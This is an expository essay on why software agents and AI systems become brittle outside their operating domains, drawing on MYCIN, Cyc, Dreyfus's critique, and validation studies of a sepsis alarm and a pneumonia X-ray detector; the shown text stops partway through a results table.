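# Why software agents fail outside their operating parameters, and whether they can match human judgement of context

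## What operating parameters are and what happens beyond them

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person approving each step. Examples include the software that steers a driverless car and programs that buy and sell shares. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal one to separate agents from programs in general, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) still found no standard definition. Much current work concerns language-model agents, in which a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) makes the decisions. At each step, the model either replies in words or calls a tool, such as a database or a payment system. The tool's output is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step.

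An agent's operating parameters are the conditions, inputs, goals and permitted actions that its makers specified or assumed. Its operating domain is the whole range of situations those parameters cover. Agents often do well inside that domain and badly outside it. Artificial intelligence researchers have long asked why this happens and whether people cope better in the situations where agents do badly.

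A hypothetical online shop uses a software agent to decide on refunds. The agent reads the order record and the customer's message. It pays if the customer asks within 30 days and the item has come back, and otherwise it refuses. These rules are its written parameters. Its unwritten parameters are that the order record is accurate and that the person asking is the person who paid.

The practice of writing down a system's domain comes from driverless cars, where the domain is called the operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the practice to AI systems in general and reports that AI auditors have paid it little attention. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies it to language-model agents and counts permission as part of the domain. An agent can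 therefore leave its domain while doing something it does well. For example, a robot may be able to steer through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it at certain hours. If it goes in anyway, every safety guarantee that depends on the domain stops holding.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when an agent leaves its domain, often with no sign that the agent has detected the change. Engineers borrowed the word from materials science. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) describes a sudden, steep decline when inputs or surroundings exceed the specified limits, and contrasts it with the behaviour of ductile materials, which bend before they break. The software equivalent of bending is graceful degradation, in which performance falls slowly, or the agent stops safely or asks for help.

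*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends graceful degradation wherever the stakes are high, because a question or an abstention is better than a confident error. This advice is hard to carry out, because an agent that asks for help with strange cases must first tell them from ordinary ones. That takes discrimination, which here means the ability to tell apart situations that call for different actions. An agent without it can ask about everything, which makes it useless, or about nothing.

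### Three ways out of the domain

The simplest way for an agent to leave its operating parameters is to meet a situation that nobody listed. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle because it overheats, and customers who bought one seven months ago ask the shop for a refund. The agent refuses because they are past the 30-day limit. This refusal looks exactly like the agent's correct ones, so nothing in the shop's records marks it as a mistake.

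An input can also change meaning while looking the same. Suppose that for years a "yes" in the field "item returned" has meant that a warehouse worker opened the parcel. The shop then moves to drop-off lockers, where "yes" means that a machine scanned a label. The agent keeps paying refunds, now sometimes for parcels that don't contain the item. This is harder to catch than the recall because each record, on its own, could have come from the year before.

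An agent may also act on a false assumption about where it is. Suppose an engineer asks it to issue five hundred trial refunds. According to its instructions, it is connected to a practice copy of the payment system, but it is connected to the real one, so steps that would be right in the practice copy each cost money. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of such literal-minded machines in 1950, and David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how complex systems fail, revived the warning for AI agents. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) describes the danger as a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in.

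*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision and action, with the caution that these labels describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. In the locker case, the agent observes the "yes" and makes the payment correctly, but it fails at understanding, the step that links an input to its significance for the task. It would therefore pass checks on whether it read the record and followed the rule.

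Ezell and colleagues also describe a case similar to the refund shop. A customer-support agent usually looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but sometimes it reaches a limit on look-ups and gives generic advice instead. This is a fallback, which is whatever an agent does when it cannot continue normally. It is a poor fallback unless the customer learns that the advice is generic.

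### Why rules and examples both leave gaps

The shop could improve the rule by paying for recalled kettles whatever the date. But the recall covers only one batch. Some customers have already received a replacement from the manufacturer. Others threw the kettle away because it was dangerous and have nothing to send back. Each exception needs its own exceptions. This is related to what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

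Worse, people leave out of a specification whatever they take for granted. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) argues that an AI system needs more than knowledge of its domain, and that designers should also identify the implicit constraints and put them in a form the system can use. That would help, but only with constraints that somebody identifies. Before the lockers came, nobody at the shop would have thought to write "a yes means that a person has looked in the box". Instructions in ordinary language have the same weakness. Ezell and colleagues note that a request for a "concise" summary leaves room for interpretation, unlike a request for three sentences, and that developers' standing instructions can include too little about an agent's role.

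A trained agent learns from a record of past decisions instead of following rules that someone wrote. Suppose the shop trains its agent on 50,000 decisions by human clerks. If no recall happened in those years, the record contains no examples of one. Less obviously, many different rules fit the same record. If honest customers with broken goods nearly always attached a photograph, and hardly anybody else did, then "pay when the goods are broken" and "pay when there is a photograph" agree on almost every past case, and the agent may learn either. The photograph is a shortcut: a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. Another 50,000 decisions from the same years would not help much, because they would fit both rules about equally well. The rules start to give different answers when customers without broken goods learn that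 a photograph gets them paid.

According to *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), the specification of conventional software is fixed at the design stage, whereas a language-model agent infers what to do as each event arrives, within boundaries that its makers set. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds such agents well suited to work whose cases nobody can list beforehand, but holds that they should run only where people can supervise, review and override them. In the refund shop, a language-model agent might well handle the kettles correctly, since plenty of ordinary text discusses product recalls. But it would have little to reason from in the case of the lockers unless somebody told it what the shop's "yes" began to mean last month, since no text in its training describes that.

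### An example with invented numbers

How much damage this does depends on how often an agent leaves its domain, and a test can badly misjudge that. Suppose the refund agent decides correctly in 99.5% of cases inside its domain and in 60% of cases outside. Suppose too that 1% of the test cases lie outside, but 10% of the cases in real use. All these figures are made up for illustration. For 10,000 requests they give:

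| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Requests inside the domain | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 49.5 | 45 |
| Requests outside the domain | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 40 | 400 |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.9% | about 4.5% |

If *p* is the share of requests outside the domain, the failure rate is 0.005(1 − *p*) + 0.40*p* = 0.005 + 0.395*p*. The rate rises fivefold between the two columns, even though the agent is the same and the test was accurate for the requests it contained.

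The test can also lead engineers to choose the wrong repair. Suppose they raise accuracy inside the domain from 99.5% to 99.9%. The failure rate drops from 0.9% to 0.5% in the test, but only from 4.45% to 4.09% in real use. By the measure in *Brittle System Analysis*, the ratio of performance within tolerance to performance beyond it, the agent has become slightly more brittle. Suppose instead that they leave accuracy unchanged and have the agent pass a random half of the outside requests to a clerk who decides them correctly. This looks like the weaker improvement in the test, where the failure rate falls only to about 0.7%, but in real use the rate falls to 2.45%.

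### Woods on sudden collapse

The arithmetic works only if someone knows where the domain ends and what share of requests falls beyond it. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) gives reasons to doubt that anyone knows either. It defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries for handling change. The boundary is a transition zone that may be sharp or blurred and that moves as conditions change. The people who run the system tend to misjudge where it is and to be overconfident in their estimate.

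He attributes the suddenness of the fall to saturation. A system under strain uses up its capacity to respond, but its results may look normal while some capacity remains. Once none is left, the system can't respond to the next disturbance. In the refund shop, the spare capacity might be two clerks who read complaints and quietly reverse the agent's worst refusals. They can manage ten a day. A recall that brings three hundred complaints in a week overwhelms them, and the shop goes from looking fine to being in trouble within days, though the agent's decisions are no worse than before.

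The clerks' work also explains why nobody saw the failure coming. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than their owners realise, because people in various roles anticipate trouble and fill the gaps. In a lecture abstract, Woods adds that systems fail less often than their design would suggest, for the same reason. A manager who concluded from the shop's good record that the clerks were unnecessary would remove one of the causes of that record.

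Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance past the boundary with new resources, responses and priorities, as emergency departments do after a mass-casualty accident. This is more than graceful degradation, which an agent achieves when it halts and asks about the kettles. Graceful extensibility requires somebody to work out what a recall involves and change the shop's practice that afternoon.

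Woods's evidence comes mostly from case studies of whole organisations, such as hospitals and the engineers who keep large digital services running, so applying it to a single piece of software is partly an analogy. He does apply it to software in the 2025 slides, where he says AI developers overestimate their algorithms and underestimate exceptions and surprises. He gives no figures for how much they do so.

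### The contextual-judgement argument

Contextual judgement means deciding what to do by what matters in the particular situation, including facts that no rule or training example mentioned. Many writers hold that people have it and software agents lack it. The argument has three premises:

1. Software agents act only on distinctions that somebody specified, or that training instilled, in advance.
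2. Real situations sometimes turn on distinctions that nobody foresaw.
3. People can supply those distinctions when the situation arises.

If all three hold, there will be situations in which a competent person does the right thing and an agent cannot, except by luck.

The first premise is the most contested. Its crude form is the popular belief that a computer merely obeys simple commands, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set out to explain in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). That belief was too crude even then, because programs in the 1950s had already solved problems that their programmers could not have solved for them step by step, by trying various kinds of move until one worked. A careful version of the premise allows for this, and says that an agent can combine the distinctions it has but cannot get beyond them. But a modern language model has an enormous number of distinctions,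 and combining them may be enough for much of what looks like judgement. If the agent gets the kettle recall right, it may have exercised contextual judgement, or it may have used a distinction learned in advance from other people's recalls. The shop's owners did not foresee the recall, but the training text in a sense covered it, so anyone who uses the premise has to say whose foresight counts.

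There is less to dispute in the second. Woods holds that every system, however successful, meets events outside its boundaries, and that these events are failures of somebody's model of the world, not just rare cases within a known range. How often this happens and how much harm it does are still open questions. A hospital may not be able to tolerate even one wrong dose, while a shop can tolerate a few wrong refusals a month.

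In the lecture abstract, Woods credits the rescue work only to "(some) people in some roles". A clerk who fears for her job may apply the 30-day rule to the kettles as rigidly as any program. Organisations also explain away evidence that their usual approach has stopped working, and Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as an example. A fair comparison must also give people and agents the same resources. The clerk who gets the recall right may have seen the news, telephoned the manufacturer and had the authority to bend a rule. An agent without a news feed, a telephone or that authority might fail for that reason, whatever its capacity for judgement.

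People draw two different conclusions from this argument. One is that no software agent could ever match people in situations that nobody foresaw. The other is that the agents people build and use today cannot. Failures of existing agents, however many there are, support only the second conclusion. To support the first, someone would have to explain why all software must be confined to distinctions fixed in advance when the human brain, which also learned what it knows from past experience, is not.

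Kriuk (2026), in the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes a limited case that larger models cover far more tasks than their predecessors but depend as much as ever on human choices about data, objectives and prompts. In his words, "The human has been moved, not removed." He gives no measurements, and he expects research to reduce the dependence, so his argument does not support the claim of permanence. Dependence on human design also does not determine whether a system can match human judgement, since a system designed entirely by people could still respond sensibly to a recall that none of them had imagined. Testing this requires giving agents and people the same unforeseen cases, with the same information and freedom to act, and counting how often each responds sensibly. The result would apply only to the agents tested, and later agents could overturn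 it.

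## Rule-based expert systems: MYCIN and Cyc

MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later also for meningitis. A physician decided whether to act on its advice, so strictly speaking it was not quite a software agent. It is still a good first test of the contextual-judgement argument, because its makers wrote down its distinctions one by one, leaving little doubt about which ones it had.

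### From a laboratory result to a prescription

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, as van Melle (1978) explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. To decide whether a patient needed treatment, it looked up the rules that could settle the question. If a rule depended on a fact the program lacked, finding that fact became a new goal with rules of its own. If no rule could supply the fact, the program asked the physician. A consultation took 50 or 60 questions, and the number of rules grew to about 500.

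*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) works through one of these rules: if an organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. Gram-negative bacteria are one of the two broad groups identified by a dye test. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and +1 (certain). The expert who supplied the rule chose it to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

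The facts about the organism have certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's example the program has "gram-negative" at 1.0, "rod" at 0.8 and "aerobic" at 0.6. It takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

If another rule supports the same conclusion with strength *y*, the program combines it with the existing value *x* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For example, a hypothetical second rule with strength 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74. The program treats a conclusion with a value of 0.2 or less as not known, and rules that depend on it do not fire.

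These numbers were a practical compromise, and the team later had to change how MYCIN combined them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the team's history of the project, describes a fault in the original method, which added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule worth 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199. This was just under the threshold, so the program ignored a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence favoured. From about 1977, a new formula divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives more than 0.99 in this case.

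MYCIN could recommend a drug without first identifying the bacterium causing an infection. In van Melle's sample consultation, a 55-year-old man has a blood infection that any of four bacteria might be causing. MYCIN recommends one antibiotic, gentamicin, that works against all four, and calculates a dose of 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days.

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the best evidence of how well this worked. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed for each case from the same written summary, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the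 prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 2 among all five |
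| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings, but the best faculty specialist got 50, and that gap means little with only ten cases. The program was probably about as good as the specialists at this task. It also recommended drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who treated the patients missed nothing, but they did so by prescribing two or three antibiotics in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough.

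Rules have an advantage with rare diseases. Five of the seven misses in the last column came in a case of tuberculous meningitis, for which the prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. Yu and colleagues point out that a physician has to think of a rare disease to recognise it, whereas a program with the disease in its rules always checks for it.

All ten cases, however, lay inside MYCIN's operating domain, and nobody in the study examined a patient. Someone else had already done that, decided which findings were worth recording, and written the summary.

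### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, describes a case in which MYCIN fails. If a user tells the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that.

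Cholera causes diarrhoea that drains water and salts from the body so quickly that the patient can die within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the lost water and salts. To get from the bacterium to that treatment, a program would need to represent that the infection causes this loss and that the loss can kill before an antibiotic can help. It would also need to represent that the goal is to keep the patient alive.

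MYCIN could not represent such facts. According to McCarthy, its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were barely represented, since the program collected facts about one patient at a time and could not compare two. A programmer could have added the advice "for cholera, replace fluids", and MYCIN would have passed this test, but the addition would not have helped with the next infection that kills in a way its rules did not cover.

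The program gave no sign that anything was wrong. It could detect one sort of unfamiliar case, a bacterium that was not on its list. If a user typed the name of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified only after MYCIN was finished, it replied "unrecognized response". But the cholera bacterium was on the list, so MYCIN accepted the answer. McCarthy also maliciously told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's history, MYCIN accepted that as well. Both terms were in its vocabulary, and it had no rule against combining them.

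The cholera case shows one way MYCIN could fail, but not how often it would have done so, and it would be unfair to count it as a medical disaster. MYCIN was for blood infections and meningitis, and its documentation explained its limits. McCarthy himself expected that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. The experts he asked about selling the program to doctors were divided. Some thought it would be fine if somebody kept its medical knowledge up to date, while others said it was nowhere near usable because it had no way to detect when a case was beyond its limits. Nobody ever tried it on a hospital ward. The team stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, mainly because the computers that could run it cost too much and few physicians wanted to type answers to 50 questions.

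MYCIN relied on the physician to judge whether it suited a case. In an earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy (1983) argued that until programs have common sense, a person must use theirs to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. A sensible physician using MYCIN could cope with cholera even though MYCIN alone could not, and its score of 65% does not measure that difference.

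A subtler problem was that even a correct rule could leave out its reason. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug stains growing teeth, but William Clancey, a member of the team, pointed out that the rule didn't include this reason. A physician who knows it can decide that stained teeth matter less than treating a child who might otherwise die, but a program that has only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

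### Telephones and rowing boats

The obvious remedy is to write down the missing knowledge. McCarthy had advocated this since 1958, and by 1969 he and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes had run into the frame problem. They wanted to prove in formal logic that one person could talk to another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They could not complete the proof until they added a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

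Nobody would think of telling a person that an action leaves most things unchanged. In ordinary logic, however, a program can conclude that something stays the same only if some statement entails it. With *n* actions and *m* properties of the world, a programmer may need *nm* statements about what does not change. A hypothetical hospital program with 100 actions and 300 properties could need 30,000 of them, nearly all as obvious as "taking a temperature does not alter the patient's blood group".

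The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's example, from a 1980 paper, is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A reader can always add more conditions: the hull must not leak, the boat must not be chained to the bank, and the rower must be strong enough for the current.

Adding rules does not complete the list, just as it didn't for the refund shop's recalled kettles. Somebody with the key can use a chained boat, unless the lock has rusted. Conditions also interact. A small leak doesn't matter on a short crossing, and neither does a weak rower in slack water, but together they may sink the boat on a wide river. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations. Most need no rule of their own, but somebody has to work out which do.

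McCarthy himself proposed that programs reason by default instead of listing exceptions in advance. A program would assume that the boat will work unless the known facts imply otherwise. He formalised this as circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. This is an improvement, because a program can now decide to row across without first proving that there is no chain. But it must still recognise a reason for doubt. A person who feels water around their ankles does this at once, but the program needs a statement that connects water in the bottom of a boat with the boat soon being useless. MYCIN's advice on cholera in effect assumed by default that the antibiotic would have time to work, and none of the program's rules could overturn that assumption.

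### Cyc: writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat set out to supply the missing statements by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, adopted McCarthy's diagnosis that expert systems are brittle because they lack common sense. They argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails. Some of that general knowledge is in encyclopedias, but more of it is what encyclopedias assume their readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies with things they know from quite different fields. The plan was to spend a decade building a store of knowledge large enough for a program to do the same.

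Cyc held its knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots. In the frame for irrigation, the slot for what it transports contains "water", the slot for recipients contains "plants", and another records that it helps them grow. The frame for teaching has students as recipients and records that it helps them learn. A program can find the analogy between the two by matching their slots. Lenat and colleagues hoped to use such matches to fill gaps in Cyc's knowledge. If Cyc held a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, and had already linked medicine with warfare, it could suggest that somebody create a medical counterpart to the rule and draft much of it.

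One example from Lenat and colleagues shows how much work this involved. They found six possible meanings in the sentence "Grebes have small wings." A grebe is a water bird, and its wings might be short in absolute length, shorter than those of most water birds, or small relative to the rest of its body. In the article they were encoding, the sentence meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body compared with those of other water birds. Each reading needed its own kind of slot, with its own definition, whereas a human reader picks the right one without noticing the others.

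Lenat expected to write only a critical mass of knowledge by hand, after which Cyc would gather more by reading and learning, from the mid-1990s on. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". In a progress report, also called *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude in another five years.

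A much later article in the magazine Cognitive World reports that Cyc holds 15 million items, most of them general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". Although the article is favourable to Cyc, it still describes the brittleness of AI as a bottleneck that people are working to remove.

Cyc did produce some striking results. In a well-known demonstration, a user asked for pictures of someone smiling, and the program found one whose caption said only that a man was helping his daughter take her first step. Cyc combined general statements that parents love their children, that a first step is a milestone, that people are happy when those they love reach a milestone, and that happy people smile. Nobody had entered the fact that this man was smiling, so the crude version of the first premise of the contextual-judgement argument fails here too.

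But a demonstration doesn't show how often Cyc would have missed a link that a child would make. The overrun is easier to interpret, though still open to dispute. Lenat's supporters can argue that the store was still too small, and that common sense would come with enough statements. Critics can argue that no number of statements would be enough. Decades of delays make the critics' view more plausible but don't prove it, since a project can also fail because it lacks money or uses a clumsy way to represent things.

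### Dreyfus on skill

Among the critics, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, developed that view most fully. His book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972, before MYCIN was finished. He thought that common sense was mostly know-how, like the ability to swim, which no list of facts could capture, however long.

One of his examples is a bet on a horse race. A gambler normally looks at the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. It could also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Goldenrod wouldn't be on any gambler's checklist, but a gambler who hears about the allergy and sees goldenrod growing beside the track understands at once what it means for the bet. A program that considers only the listed features will miss this, and it can't solve the problem by considering every fact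 in the world, because it would never finish and place a bet.

Dreyfus argued that even if the program had a further rule for picking out the relevant facts, somebody or something would have to judge when that rule applies, and that if this judgement required another rule, the series of rules would never end. At some point a person has to see what the situation calls for without consulting a rule.

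In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people become skilled. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the feel and sound of the car and has often forgotten the number. The brothers argued that experts who dictate rules to a programmer are going back to the rules they followed as learners. They also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers that he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move against a strong but slightly weaker opponent. He more than held his own, though the sums should have left him little attention for analysing the position.

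This result comes from only one player. It suggests that a master doesn't need to follow rules consciously to play well, but it can't rule out that Kaplan's brain was doing something a scientist could describe by rules, even though he could not. The endless chain of rules has a similar weakness as an argument about machines in general. A computer does not consult a second rule to apply the first, because its circuits carry out the step, much as a person's nerves do. Dreyfus's argument does, however, cast doubt on whether a designer can write out beforehand everything that might turn out to be relevant.

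MYCIN, a program made of rules, did as well as Stanford's specialists when both worked from written summaries. This seems to count against his view, but on that view the physician who examined the patient and chose what to record had already done the part of the job that no rule could do.

### Two replies to Dreyfus

Logicians can answer that they have solved the frame problem, at least as McCarthy and Hayes stated it. It took some time. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that simple default reasoning went wrong on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The logic allowed the gun to unload itself during the wait, because that required no more abnormal events than the victim's death did. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution for a broad class of cases, which needs one statement for each property:

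a property holds after an action ⇔ the action brought it about, or it held before and the action did not end it

A man has a telephone after looking up a number if looking it up gave him one, or if he already had one and looking up the number did not take it away. In the hypothetical hospital program, 300 such statements, plus a list of what each action requires, replace the 30,000. The sheer number of dull statements was therefore not proof that formal common sense was impossible.

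The solution works, however, only if the statement mentions every way in which the property can begin or end. If its author forgot about theft, the program will conclude that the man still has his telephone after a burglary. Reiter's method makes it easy to state that nothing else changes, but somebody still has to identify everything that does. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists a "closed world", meaning a reasonably small vocabulary that covers the problem, among the conditions that make a problem suitable for MYCIN's methods. Neither Dreyfus's gambler nor a physician using a program for blood infections on a cholera patient is in a closed world, so the reply does not answer Dreyfus's point about relevance.

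The other reply is that a program can learn from examples instead of being given a list of rules. A neural network, a program whose behaviour is set by a very large number of adjustable values, learns this way, and nobody has to put into words what it learns. If skilled judgement can't be fully specified, that is a reason to train a system instead of writing one. Current language models, which learned from text in this way, give sensible answers to many questions that nobody prepared them for, and any of them will mention fluids when asked how to treat cholera.

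Dreyfus conceded much of this when he reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He accepted that neural networks escaped his objection to rules, and he reserved his harshest criticism for Cyc. Learned systems became good at tasks such as recognising faces, where hand-written rules had done badly. This supports his doubts about rules, but it contradicts his conclusion that computers could not acquire such skills, if he meant all programs.

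Dreyfus then asked whether a trained network has learned the same similarities that people recognize, or only a shortcut. The customers' photographs in the refund shop raise the same question. He suspected that a machine would have to share people's bodies, needs and upbringing before it shared their sense of what matters. He had no proof, and the competence language models have gained from text alone is evidence against the strongest form of this view. But his question still applies to any particular system, and a good score on familiar cases does not answer it.

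## Medical predictors moved to new hospitals

MYCIN's limits were fairly easy to find because people had written its rules one at a time. A program that learns from hospital records has no list of rules to inspect, but its limits depend on where those records come from. They come from particular hospitals in particular years, with their own scanners, patients and note-taking habits. Together these make up the program's operating domain, even if nobody describes it. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those where the system is used.

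Two American studies, one of a sepsis alarm and one of a pneumonia detector, became standard examples of what such a shift can do. Both programs only give advice, so, like MYCIN, they are not quite software agents. Newer work has changed the conclusions that both studies support.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

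Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

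The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital must still choose the score that triggers an alert. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients (6,971) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis (843). Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

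Part of the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 comes from measuring sepsis differently, rather than from moving to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored any score that came after a clinician had stepped in. A model can do well on Epic's version of the task by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, and the original model did use antibiotics as an input. Singh disagreed with Epic about what sepsis is and when it starts, but did not call its analysis wrong.

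The 2021 study therefore changed both the hospital and the definition. Two studies from 2026 help to separate the two effects. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition to 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so its accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second version under three established definitions at the same nine hospitals, all part of Mass General Brigham. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Accuracy also varied by department. Under one of those definitions, the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department,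 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at all four health systems. But every health system had first tuned it on its own past patients, so the study can't show how well it would have done without tuning. Even after tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

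False alarms remain common too. To find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The new model also has an operating parameter that a hospital can easily overlook. Epic does not consider the model's scores reliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count available.

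### The hospital as a shortcut

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a neural network using a real shortcut, similar to the customers' photographs in the invented refund shop example. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

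The same network did better on the mixed test than on X-rays from either hospital alone, where its AUC was 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. This was because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test.

Simple arithmetic reproduces that figure. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If one of each is drawn at random, there is about a 73% chance that the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so ranking them by hospital alone puts them in the right order. There is about a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, and then a random ranking is right half the time. This gives 0.73 plus half of 0.25,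 or roughly 0.86.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of pictures with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

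None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as evidence, but an experiment with altered pneumonia rates comes much closer. Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH in the training set | AUC on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
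|---|---|---|
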